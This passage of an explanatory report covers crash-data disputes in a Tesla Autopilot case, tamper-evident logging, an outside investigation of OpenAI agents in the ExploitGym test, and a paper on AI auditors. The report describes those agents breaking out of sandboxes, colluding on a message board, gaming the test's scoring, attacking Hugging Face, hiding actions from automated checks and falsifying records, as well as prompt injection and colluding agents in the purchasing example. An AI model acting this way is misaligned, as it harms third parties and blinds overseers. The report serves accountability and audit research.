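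Tesla's records also showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving in the three months he had owned the car. He often got around them by stopping, shifting into park and starting again. Tesla had logged this pattern but hadn't significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

### How the record went missing

After a crash, a Tesla's computer bundles its data into a file called a snapshot and sends it to the company. According to the *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025), Tesla's system normally lists the snapshot in an index under the ID of the car's Autopilot computer, then unpacks the files and spreads them across its servers, where they can be found under the ID of the trip. Tesla can turn these files into a video of what the car detected and planned to do.

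Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla's servers confirmed within moments that they had received the snapshot. The car then "unlinked" its own copy, which is standard practice. Unlinking marks a file for deletion, but the contents usually stay on the chip until new data overwrites them.

About two months later, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. A technician copied data from the computer that ran the central screen and told the investigator that the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never switched on the other computer, which ran Autopilot and held the snapshot. Tesla withdrew his statement after finding evidence that contradicted it.

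Benavides Leon's family sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued a year later. When their lawyers requested the crash data in May 2023, Tesla found video from the front camera and some diagnostic logs. It searched for the snapshot under both IDs, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent it. At a hearing in May 2024, Tesla said it had already produced all the data it had.

The plaintiffs got the two computers from the Highway Patrol that August. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' expert, a hacker known online as greentheonly, objected because starting it could trigger software updates and overwrite the unlinked files. He worked from a forensic copy, an exact duplicate of the computer's stored data. In October, he found the snapshot within minutes, along with the confirmation that Tesla had received it.

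Few audit findings are ever confirmed as clearly as this one, because Tesla then admitted that it had the file.

### Lost or withheld

The two sides explained the missing snapshot very differently:

| | The plaintiffs' account | Tesla's account |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's servers | Someone tried to delete the snapshot after the system had indexed it | Searches under both IDs found nothing, so it was reasonable to conclude that the car hadn't sent it |
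| The police inquiry in 2019 | Tesla persuaded the investigator not to request the snapshot | Tesla was "clumsy" with the data but did nothing improper |
| The copy in the car | Tesla tried to delete or overwrite it | Tesla had no reason to try the plaintiffs' "unconventional and untested" recovery method |
| Motive | The data would expose Autopilot's failures | Tesla had no reason to hide data showing that the driver had time to react |

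In April 2025, Judge Beth Bloom found that Tesla had been negligent, but she didn't find enough evidence that it had deliberately withheld the snapshot or tried to destroy it. The plaintiffs had asked her to rule against Tesla without a trial, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. She refused both requests but ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' legal and expert costs for obtaining and analysing the data.

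Her order doesn't explain why the searches failed. According to Thadani and Siddiqui, a manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the central copy. Tesla later argued that the plaintiffs' own experts had confirmed the relevant data was never deleted. Both statements could be true if someone removed the index entries but left the files on the servers, though this is only a guess.

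A judge in another Florida case over a death reached a harsher conclusion about Tesla, finding in October 2025 that the company had wilfully or deliberately disregarded two orders to hand over records, according to CleanTechnica (2025). Tesla's own witness had testified that employees could find those records by clicking on hyperlinks, Electrek reports.

When a company says it doesn't have a record, it may never have had it, may have lost it, or may be hiding it. Unless someone else has a copy, an outsider usually can't tell which. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* could check Tesla's claim because the police had kept the car's computers for five years and nothing had overwritten the file.

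### What the record showed the jury

Greentheonly used the snapshot to make a video, which the plaintiffs played at the trial in the summer of 2025. It showed the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, a car covers 91 feet a second, so these detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs had also argued before the trial that other logs, which Tesla produced late, would prove that the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, or nearly four seconds before impact.

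The difference matters because a car braking hard on a dry road needs very roughly 130 to 160 feet to stop from that speed. At 170 feet, the car could barely have stopped even if it had braked at once. At 350 feet, it would have had plenty of room, and a warning might have given McGee time to react.

Both sides used the video. Tesla's lawyer said it showed that McGee could have avoided the crash if he had been watching the road, while the plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed that the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. The record couldn't settle what the car should have done. Before the trial, the two sides still disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

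The jury also heard a lot about the missing data. In its request for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that three witnesses had testified about nothing else. Judge Bloom ruled that the issue was irrelevant to punitive damages, according to Tesla because nothing linked its handling of the data to the injuries. But she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that this handling showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla has a reasonable complaint about that, since the judge had not found a deliberate cover-up. We don't know how much the argument influenced the jury.

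In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. It ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in a ruling made public in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it, according to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026).

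Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group, supports Tesla on punitive damages, arguing that Autopilot met industry standards and that the driver was mostly at fault. The plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence of defects and of misleading claims about Autopilot (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

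### What vehicle regulators can demand

Many cars have an event data recorder, a small memory that saves readings such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. Newer rules add crash reports and logs for automated driving:

| Rule | What it requires | Who gets the data |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on event data recorders (Part 563) | If a car has a recorder, it must save set readings from the seconds around a crash | The car's owner, and others with consent or a court order; manufacturers must make a reading tool commercially available |
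| US crash-reporting order, in force since 2021 | Companies must report serious crashes in which automated driving or driver assistance was in use shortly before impact | The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes much of the data |
| EU General Safety Regulation | Every new car sold since July 2024 must have a recorder, and its data must be anonymous | National authorities, for accident research and analysis |
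| UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping | The car must log when the system turns on or off, asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre | Anyone national law allows, through a standard interface |

None of these rules requires a manufacturer to keep a file like the snapshot, with camera images and a list of detected objects. UN Regulation 157 comes closest, because the log it requires must survive a crash and resist tampering. But it covers systems that drive without constant supervision, so it doesn't apply to Autopilot.

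The US order would now require Tesla to report a crash like McGee's. The report would show that Autopilot had been on, but it is only the company's summary. NHTSA can also demand the underlying files in an investigation. In one investigation, it gave Tesla until 9 March 2026 to supply video and other data (NHTSA, 2026). Tesla had said it first needed to finish a list of incidents, then search for the files and convert them into a readable format. NHTSA has far more power than a private plaintiff, but it still depends on the manufacturer to search for the files.

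### Proving that a log hasn't changed

Cryptography can make a company's claims about its logs easier to check. The simplest tool is the hash described earlier. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 32-byte code. Changing a single pixel in a crash video would give a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code.

If McGee's car had sent a hash of the snapshot to an outside witness, such as a regulator or an insurer, right after the crash, the plaintiffs would have known from the start that a snapshot existed. They could also have checked that any file Tesla produced was the same one. The witness couldn't have reconstructed the video from the 32-byte hash. If Tesla had produced nothing, the plaintiffs couldn't have told from the hash whether the company had lost the file or was hiding it.

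A hash chain, the method of linking log entries described earlier, protects a whole sequence of records if the witness holds the latest code. But checking one record can take a lot of data, because the auditor has to recompute every later code. To confirm that the 300,000th record belongs to a chain of a million, an auditor needs the hashes of the 700,000 records after it, or about 22 megabytes.

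A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, makes this check much smaller. Suppose a log contains eight records, A to H. The computer hashes each record, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which turns eight codes into four. It repeats this to get two codes and then one, called the root, and sends the root to the witness. To prove that record C is in the log, the company gives the auditor C and three codes: the hash of D, the code for A and B, and the code for E to H. The auditor then takes three steps:

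1. She hashes C and combines the result with the hash of D to get the code for C and D.
2. She combines this with the code for A and B to get the code for A to D.
3. She combines that with the code for E to H to get the root.

If her root matches the witness's copy, C was in the log when the company sent the root. She can check this without seeing any of the other records.

Each level of the tree halves the number of hashes, so a million records need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). The proof for one record is about 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the log to two million records would add only one hash.

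As with a chain, the witness is essential, because the company could otherwise rebuild the whole tree. The company also has to send roots often, because sending one every hour gives it up to an hour to alter a record unnoticed. It could also send different roots to different witnesses, so the witnesses should compare what they receive. Public logs of website security certificates already use Merkle trees on a very large scale, and browsers such as Chrome check that a site's certificate has been logged.

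A Merkle tree can also prove that a record is absent. If the entries are sorted by car ID, the company can show two neighbouring entries whose IDs fall on either side of the missing one, though the auditor also needs assurance that the whole list is sorted. Such a proof could still have misled the plaintiffs in *Benavides*. By Tesla's account, its index had no entry for McGee's car, so the company could have honestly proved that the entry was absent while the files were still on its servers.

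### Signing records inside the car

A witness can't tell whether a hash came from the car or from someone at the company. A protected chip in the car can help by signing each record's hash with a secret key that is designed never to leave the chip. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The chip can also number its signatures, so an auditor who receives numbers 4,417, 4,418 and 4,420 knows that 4,419 is missing.

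A signature covers only what happens to a document after signing. For example, Judge Bloom issued the court's sanctions order on 14 April 2025, and the public copy carries a digital attestation from the US Government Publishing Office dated 19 December. The attestation certifies that the document hasn't changed since it was disseminated, but it can't show whether the judge had all the facts.

| Remedy | What it can prove | What it can't prove |
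|---|---|---|
| Hash held by a witness | The file matches the one hashed earlier | Where the file is now, or why it is missing |
| Hash chain with its latest code held by a witness | Nobody has changed, removed or reordered earlier entries since then | That the company logged every event |
| Merkle tree with its root held by a witness | A particular record was in the log at that time | That the company has no other records elsewhere |
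| Signature from a protected chip | The chip signed this data, and none of its numbered signatures is missing | That the chip received every event, or received true data |

None of these remedies shows that the system recorded an event, or that a record was true when written. If a camera misidentifies a pedestrian as a signpost, or an AI agent writes a false entry about its own actions, the chip will still sign the false record. An auditor could still give more weight to records with stronger protection.

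### Costs and objections

An ordinary computer can calculate a tree for a million records in seconds. The tree contains about two million hashes, which take up 64 megabytes. The car needn't wait for a reply from the witness before it continues. Storing the records costs much more than hashing them, especially if they include video, and a hash is of little use once the company has deleted the file. A rule on tamper-evident logs would therefore also need a minimum storage period for crash data.

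Drivers may worry that a witness could track them. The witness receives only hashes, but it could guess a short record, such as "Autopilot on", by hashing every likely value and looking for a match. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. If the company later deletes the record and the random number, the remaining hash reveals almost nothing about the driver. The timing of a hash could still reveal a crash. Sending hashes from many cars together at fixed intervals may be better, although this gives the company more time to alter records before their hashes are sent.

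Manufacturers can object that their logs reveal trade secrets. A Merkle proof helps because they have to disclose only the record in question. That record may still show how the software interprets a road, but courts can seal such evidence, as the title of Bloom's sanctions order shows.

More seriously, protecting data from tampering can also lock out independent experts. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has been tightening access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract it from a car that crashed today. Tesla has a legitimate reason to keep strangers out of its cars' computers, but if only the manufacturer can read the snapshot, outsiders again have to trust its account of what the car recorded. US rules already require a commercially available tool for reading event data recorders, and regulators could require one for driver-assistance data too.

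## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave three outside investigators about 1,300 transcripts in less than three weeks, whereas the plaintiffs in *Benavides* spent about 17 months trying to get one file from Tesla. The investigators still had to work out whether the set was complete, and they had six days on site to study records that would take one person decades to read.

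The transcripts came from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit software flaws. The agents should have stayed in sandboxes, cut off from the internet and from each other. Instead, about 1,200 of them used an improvised message board, mostly to discuss how to cheat on the test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They broke into parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July. In its technical report, OpenAI says it detected suspicious activity in its own network on 19 July, linked it to the breach the next day and made this public on 21 July.

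Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August 2026. They describe the gaps in their evidence almost as carefully as the incident, so the report shows unusually well what outsiders can learn from agents' logs.

### The terms

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, and took part in the investigation under contract to METR. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for two days each time.

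The outside investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they valued at about $400,000. They therefore depended on OpenAI for their main research tool.

The two sides agreed that the investigation would address seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the design of the test had contributed. The agreement excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's internal inquiry, its planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators could therefore judge what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI had supervised them properly.

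OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. Those dates excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards from May until 26 June, and their compromise of more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

The investigators couldn't query the internal research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't run experiments on it, such as repeating a task without the message board to see whether an agent still tried to break out. They also couldn't search OpenAI's servers themselves, but they could request data and question staff, and they spoke with nine researchers in some depth.

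OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. In return, the investigators could describe the terms and state at the top whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They wrote that it had not, except where they noted it in the text. OpenAI also limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report to the company contained more than 100.

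### Two logs and no clock

The investigators worked from two logs. One was a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split into hundreds or thousands of pieces. After reassembling them, the investigators counted more than 70,000 messages and files. The other was the set of transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a chunk of text, about three-quarters of an English word).

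The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To estimate these, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to check a clock, then spaced the steps in between evenly. Suppose a transcript shows 10:00 at step 100 and 10:30 at step 160. The investigators would assume half a minute per step and place step 120 at 10:10. But if one of the 20 steps after 10:00 was a 20-minute download, step 120 happened at about 10:23.

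To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one by one, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8 percent of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test somewhat understates the error for times that are actually unknown, because known times tend to cluster, which makes the hidden ones easy to estimate. The estimates are accurate enough to show which day an agent joined the attack, but not which of two agents had an idea first if they posted it within seconds of each other.

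### How the evidence grew

OpenAI chose the transcripts, and it changed its method before the last visit:

| Visit | Transcripts | How OpenAI chose them | Message-board entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Searches for signs of the attack | About 150,000, then about 1.2 million late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | About 1.2 million |
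| 15–16 August | About 1,300 in total | Added every ExploitGym transcript from 7–13 July that contained the main board's address | About 1.2 million |

The early searches were a form of risk-based sampling, so the investigators couldn't tell how many relevant transcripts they hadn't seen. On 3 August, they proposed collecting a broader set of data. They also offered to continue with the data they had if they could describe its limits, and OpenAI chose that option because collecting the rest would take much longer.

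The investigators then tested how much was missing by drawing 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcripts of the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those. Because the sample of 15 was so small, the true share of attack messages that could be traced might have been anywhere from about 7 to 45 percent. Even at 45 percent, most of the attack would have been missing from the transcripts.

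OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the investigators had roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity and invited them back to study a larger set. The new selection rule was much easier to defend because an outsider can understand it and see what it might miss, though OpenAI still ran the search itself.

### Testing whether the records were complete

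On the last visit, the investigators repeated the test with 100 new messages. They found the exact action that had written 93 of them. For six more, they found the agent that was probably responsible but not the action, often because the transcript ended too early or had lost a section when the agent's sandbox was reset. They couldn't trace the last message at all. (The report's table splits the six into groups that add up to seven, so one of the counts must be wrong, but this barely affects the result.)

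From this, they concluded that the agents in their set accounted for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts had captured a bit over 90 percent of it. They gave no margin of error, but the counts are enough to calculate one. The simplest textbook formula puts the upper limit for 99 out of 100 at 101 percent, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For a share *p* in a sample of *n*, its limits are:

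(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 95 percent confidence, *z* is 1.96, which gives:

| | Messages traced | 95 percent interval | Investigators' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's transcript is in the set | 99 of 100 | 94.6% to 99.8% | Well over 95% |
| Transcript also contains the action | 93 of 100 | 86.3% to 96.6% | A bit over 90% |

Both estimates fit the sample, although 100 messages aren't quite enough to establish "well over 95%". A sample of 1,000 with the same result would have put the lower limit at about 98 percent. The investigators estimated by a separate method that resets had erased 3 to 4 percent of the agents' activity, which is consistent with the second row.

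The test can't detect agents that read the board without posting, and it would probably miss agents that posted very little. If the set lacked 50 agents that had written one message each, a random sample of 100 from the board's roughly 63,000 messages would have only about an 8 percent chance of including any of them. Agents also communicated outside the main board. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software. The investigators thought this estimate was plausible but didn't check it carefully.

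The Consolidated Audit Trail similarly matches brokers' reports with those of exchanges, but here one company supplied both logs. Hugging Face provided a little outside confirmation by reporting that it cut off the attackers on 13 July, when the transcripts show the agents losing access.

Even a complete log can contain false records. On their third visit, the investigators learned that agents had falsified some records in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. That estimate came from an AI search, which missed at least one case that the investigators found by other means. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They also couldn't rule out that agents had edited the message board, because agents had gained enough access to do so before OpenAI copied it on 20 July.

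To address this problem, a company can record agents' actions from a separate system that the agents can't reach. This does more than hashes and signatures, which wouldn't have solved it.

### Reading a billion tokens

If the 1,300 transcripts averaged only a million tokens each, someone reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours for each one. The whole set would take about 65,000 hours, or roughly 36 years of full-time work.

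The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available OpenAI model. These analysis agents went through the full set of transcripts 12 times, looking for a different kind of behaviour each time, such as attempts to deceive humans. They rated each example from 1 to 5 for importance and wrote reports on the most notable ones. OpenAI helped by raising the models' processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

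The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators had to check. The investigators didn't have time to make much use of the results from three of the 12 searches on the last visit. For many anecdotes, they couldn't read enough of the transcript to confirm the AI's summary.

Some of the errors the investigators caught had gone unnoticed for a while. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. A search for agents that had considered warning a human returned ten examples, of which only three to six were real. These errors show that the searches produced false flags and missed things, but nobody measured how often by planting known examples in the transcripts.

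The analysis agents also tended to accept the attackers' point of view. In one case, an agent had described a malicious action in harmless-sounding terms, and the analysis agent's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewing the case suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the action. Wijk described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

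GPT-5.6 Sol had also run about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and the internal research model ran the rest. The investigators never caught GPT-5.6 Sol lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed. An honest AI analyst can still share blind spots with the agents it examines.

Using another company's model might have reduced this risk, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's system process confidential transcripts. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could have run on OpenAI's own servers. It might have been less capable, but the investigators could at least have compared its results with GPT-5.6 Sol's on a few dozen transcripts.

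Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say the investigation would have been impossible in six days without AI, which seems clearly right.

### What the logs could answer

The investigators called their answers preliminary:

| Question | Answer | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | The internal research model (about 95%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 5%) | Other models may have contributed a little |
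| What were their instructions? | To attack a test program through one specified flaw only | Agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions |
| What happened, and when? | The main board began on 8 July, the attack peaked on 11 July and most agents had stopped by 13 July | Times are estimates, and nobody knows why many agents stopped at once |
| How did the agents reason? | Most wanted to learn how the test was scored, and many recognised that the attack was out of bounds | AI classified the motives, and the investigators had little time to check |
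| Did they hide their actions? | Often from automated checks, rarely from people | Careful deception could have escaped the AI readers |
| Did they work together? | Yes, on a large scale | Some communication took place elsewhere |
| Did the test contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible | The effect of earlier training was out of scope |

The agents' motives would have been the hardest thing to learn from a conventional log. Investigators of the 2010 crash had to ask traders for their reasons, but an agent's transcript often includes them. In one transcript, an agent wrote that the attack was outside its intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. This is good evidence that the agent had registered the limit, but weaker evidence of why the agent ignored it, since a model's stated reasons can be wrong.

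### OpenAI's own report

OpenAI published its own report at the same time. At 38 pages, it was less than half as long as the investigators', but it covered a much longer period, including several warnings that came before the attack:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop.
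- On 5 July, staff found that someone had gained administrator control of an internal software service. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner. It also says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the significance of the message board. These events probably reveal more about OpenAI's responsibility than the agents' reasoning does, but the outside investigators had no mandate to examine how the company handled them.

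CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, was also among the experts OpenAI hired to assist its lawyers. It helped validate key findings and recommend improvements. In the United States, legal privilege may protect such work from disclosure, so a client can often decide how much of it the public sees. CrowdStrike's involvement makes technical errors less likely, but it gives outsiders less assurance than a report the firm had published under its own name.

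The two reports agree that impossible tasks played a large part. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

OpenAI describes the attack mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions, but the investigators concluded that most agents were more interested in how the test was scored. Their analysis agents examined 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour, and classified about 60 percent as mainly interested in the scoring and about 30 percent as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators found these categories hard to separate, so the two accounts may differ mostly in emphasis.

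The disagreement over falsified records is more serious. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that reach its automated graders and monitors, but the investigators found falsified records in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements could be true if the graders and monitors use a different log, but OpenAI would then need to explain why it gave the investigators the less reliable one.

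OpenAI drew on the investigators' work when it wrote its own report, so agreement between the two reports isn't independent confirmation. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, a commentary on both reports, thezvi (2026) faulted OpenAI for a lack of reflection on its own decisions and safety culture, and found the outside report far more revealing.

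### Was this a good precedent?

The Indian Express criticised OpenAI for dictating the terms, limiting the investigation to the week of the attack and allowing the researchers in for only a few days. The investigation officially covered more than a week, but the criticism of its scope is fair because almost all the evidence came from that week. It also excluded the subjects on which OpenAI had most to lose, such as why its staff had let the tests continue.

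The shortage of time also mattered. If the work had ended after the second visit, the published report would have been based on about 30 percent of the relevant activity and would not have mentioned that agents had falsified records. The investigators would have warned readers about the missing data, as they did in their drafts, but they couldn't have said what it contained.

Editorial control is harder to assess. The statement about redactions gives readers some protection, because the investigators could have refused to say that nothing important was missing. But METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and the three investigators didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They say these concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing a fee didn't make them fully independent,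 because they still needed OpenAI's goodwill for future access.

Wijk and colleagues nevertheless think the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was under way, showed them unredacted reasoning and allowed them to publish embarrassing findings. It also repeated their completeness test, accepted the bad result and supplied the missing transcripts. The investigators' praise seems deserved when it comes to how OpenAI shared evidence. But other companies could also copy the investigation's narrow scope and point out that two respected nonprofits had accepted it.

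A second exercise at OpenAI had stricter terms for publication. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher inside the company to review its system for monitoring agents. This was a pilot of the embedded assessments that some US proposals now favour. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code and documents and found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary in October, and this time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its public products, but the evaluators hadn't verified the fixes.

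OpenAI says in its incident report that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The pilot's findings are a good reason to have outsiders test this claim, for instance by running the current monitor on the July transcripts. The findings don't refute the claim, because the pilot examined the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, and OpenAI has since expanded it.

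### Proposals for a public investigator

In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. The board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, but it wouldn't regulate anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes in the United States, has similar powers.

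Such a board could have asked the questions that OpenAI excluded. It could have demanded records from before 26 June and questioned the staff who let the test continue. It also wouldn't need an invitation to its next investigation, so it would have less reason to soften its language.

One argument against the board is that people may speak less freely to an investigator with legal powers. Wijk and colleagues relied on researchers who volunteered their time, whereas a company's lawyers might insist on attending every interview with a federal board. A public body might also take much longer than the outside investigators, whose report appeared 37 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. Even with these drawbacks, invited researchers could publish early findings and the board could investigate the company's conduct afterwards.

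The board might not have covered this incident. The bill focuses on federal systems and other systems that support critical infrastructure. Whether Hugging Face counts could depend on how broadly the board interprets "critical infrastructure."

The bill would also create a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. The alert of 27 June could have been reported this way, but the on-call team had decided it didn't justify stopping the test, so perhaps no one would have thought to report it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam told The Indian Express that companies should have to report incidents and containment failures. A mandatory rule would work better if it listed specific triggers, such as an agent reaching the internet from a sealed sandbox, so that busy engineers didn't have to judge how serious an event was.

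The White House moved towards faster incident reporting in October, after Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. A new White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the reporting process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. Prompt reports would alert the government to an incident, but it would still have to rely on the company's account unless someone outside the company could examine the records.

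Any investigator would also depend on what the company had saved. After discovering the breach, OpenAI's staff wiped compromised machines and began rebuilding the affected systems. They had good reason to hurry, but wiping and rebuilding can destroy evidence that a subpoena weeks later can't recover. Congress could require companies to copy the affected systems before rebuilding them, and to keep the models involved in a form that investigators can run.

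## Using AI to audit an AI purchasing agent

The investigators at OpenAI needed AI agents to read the transcripts, and nobody measured how much those agents missed. Other auditors will face the same problem, because a company's software agents can easily produce more records than its audit staff can read. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a way to grade audits of AI agents, including audits by AI, and applies it to an agent that checks a company's purchases. The paper's numbers come from a mathematical model, not real audits.

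### Four faults and three audits

The purchasing agent in their example compares purchase orders, delivery records and invoices, a routine that accountants call three-way matching. If the company ordered 100 chairs, received 90 and got an invoice for 100, the agent should flag the invoice. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider four things that could go wrong:

- A supplier hides an instruction in a note, and the agent obeys it and doesn't flag a mismatch.
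- Someone submits an invoice twice, with different payment details the second time.
- An employee who operates the system rewrites its log of flagged invoices afterwards.
- The purchasing agent and an agent that audits it secretly cooperate to suppress a finding.

They then compare three arrangements. In the self-report, the purchasing agent writes a monthly statement about its own flags. In the internal audit, the company's audit team has a second agent repeat the matching using the AI provider's logs. This agent uses the same family of models and the same data connections as the purchasing agent. In the external audit, an outside firm repeats the matching with another vendor's model and rule-based software. The purchasing agent in this arrangement runs on protected hardware that signs its records.

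Ghanem and Al-Bander give both the internal audit and the self-report an overall grade of zero, though many companies would probably be satisfied with the internal audit.

### Why a second agent may add little

Two agents that run on the same model share its training, so a hidden instruction that manipulates the purchasing agent will often work on its auditor too. Models also tend to favour text they could have written, which makes them poor at evaluating each other's explanations. Ordinary software has a similar problem. In a 1986 experiment that Ghanem and Al-Bander cite, Knight and Leveson tested 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than chance would predict.

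Suppose the purchasing agent and its auditor each miss a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². If they tend to miss the same faults, the probability is higher, up to a maximum of *p*, since both can't miss more often than one does. The correlation *ρ* (the Greek letter rho) measures where the true figure lies between these limits:

*ρ* = (probability that both miss − *p*²) ÷ (*p* − *p*²)

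Since *p* − *p*² equals *p*(1 − *p*), rearranging gives:

probability that both miss = *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

If each agent misses 20 percent of faults and the misses are independent, both agents miss the same 4 percent of faults (0.2²). If the correlation between their misses is 0.9, both miss the same 18.4 percent (0.04 + 0.9 × 0.16).

| Of 1,000 faults | Independent auditor | Auditor with correlation 0.9 |
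|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent misses | 200 | 200 |
| Auditor catches, of those 200 | 160 | 16 |
| Both miss | 40 | 184 |

Both auditors would detect 80 percent of faults if tested on their own. Their detection rates differ only when they are tested on faults that the purchasing agent has already missed, which are the faults the company needs an auditor to catch.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

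A company could run several auditing agents and compare their answers. How much this helps depends again on the correlation. For *n* auditors with the same miss rate and the same correlation between every pair, the share of them that miss a fault has a variance of:

*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

For *m* independent auditors, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*. Setting the two equal shows how many independent auditors the panel is worth:

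*m* = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With a correlation of *ρ* = 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only two, because *m* cannot exceed 1/*ρ*.

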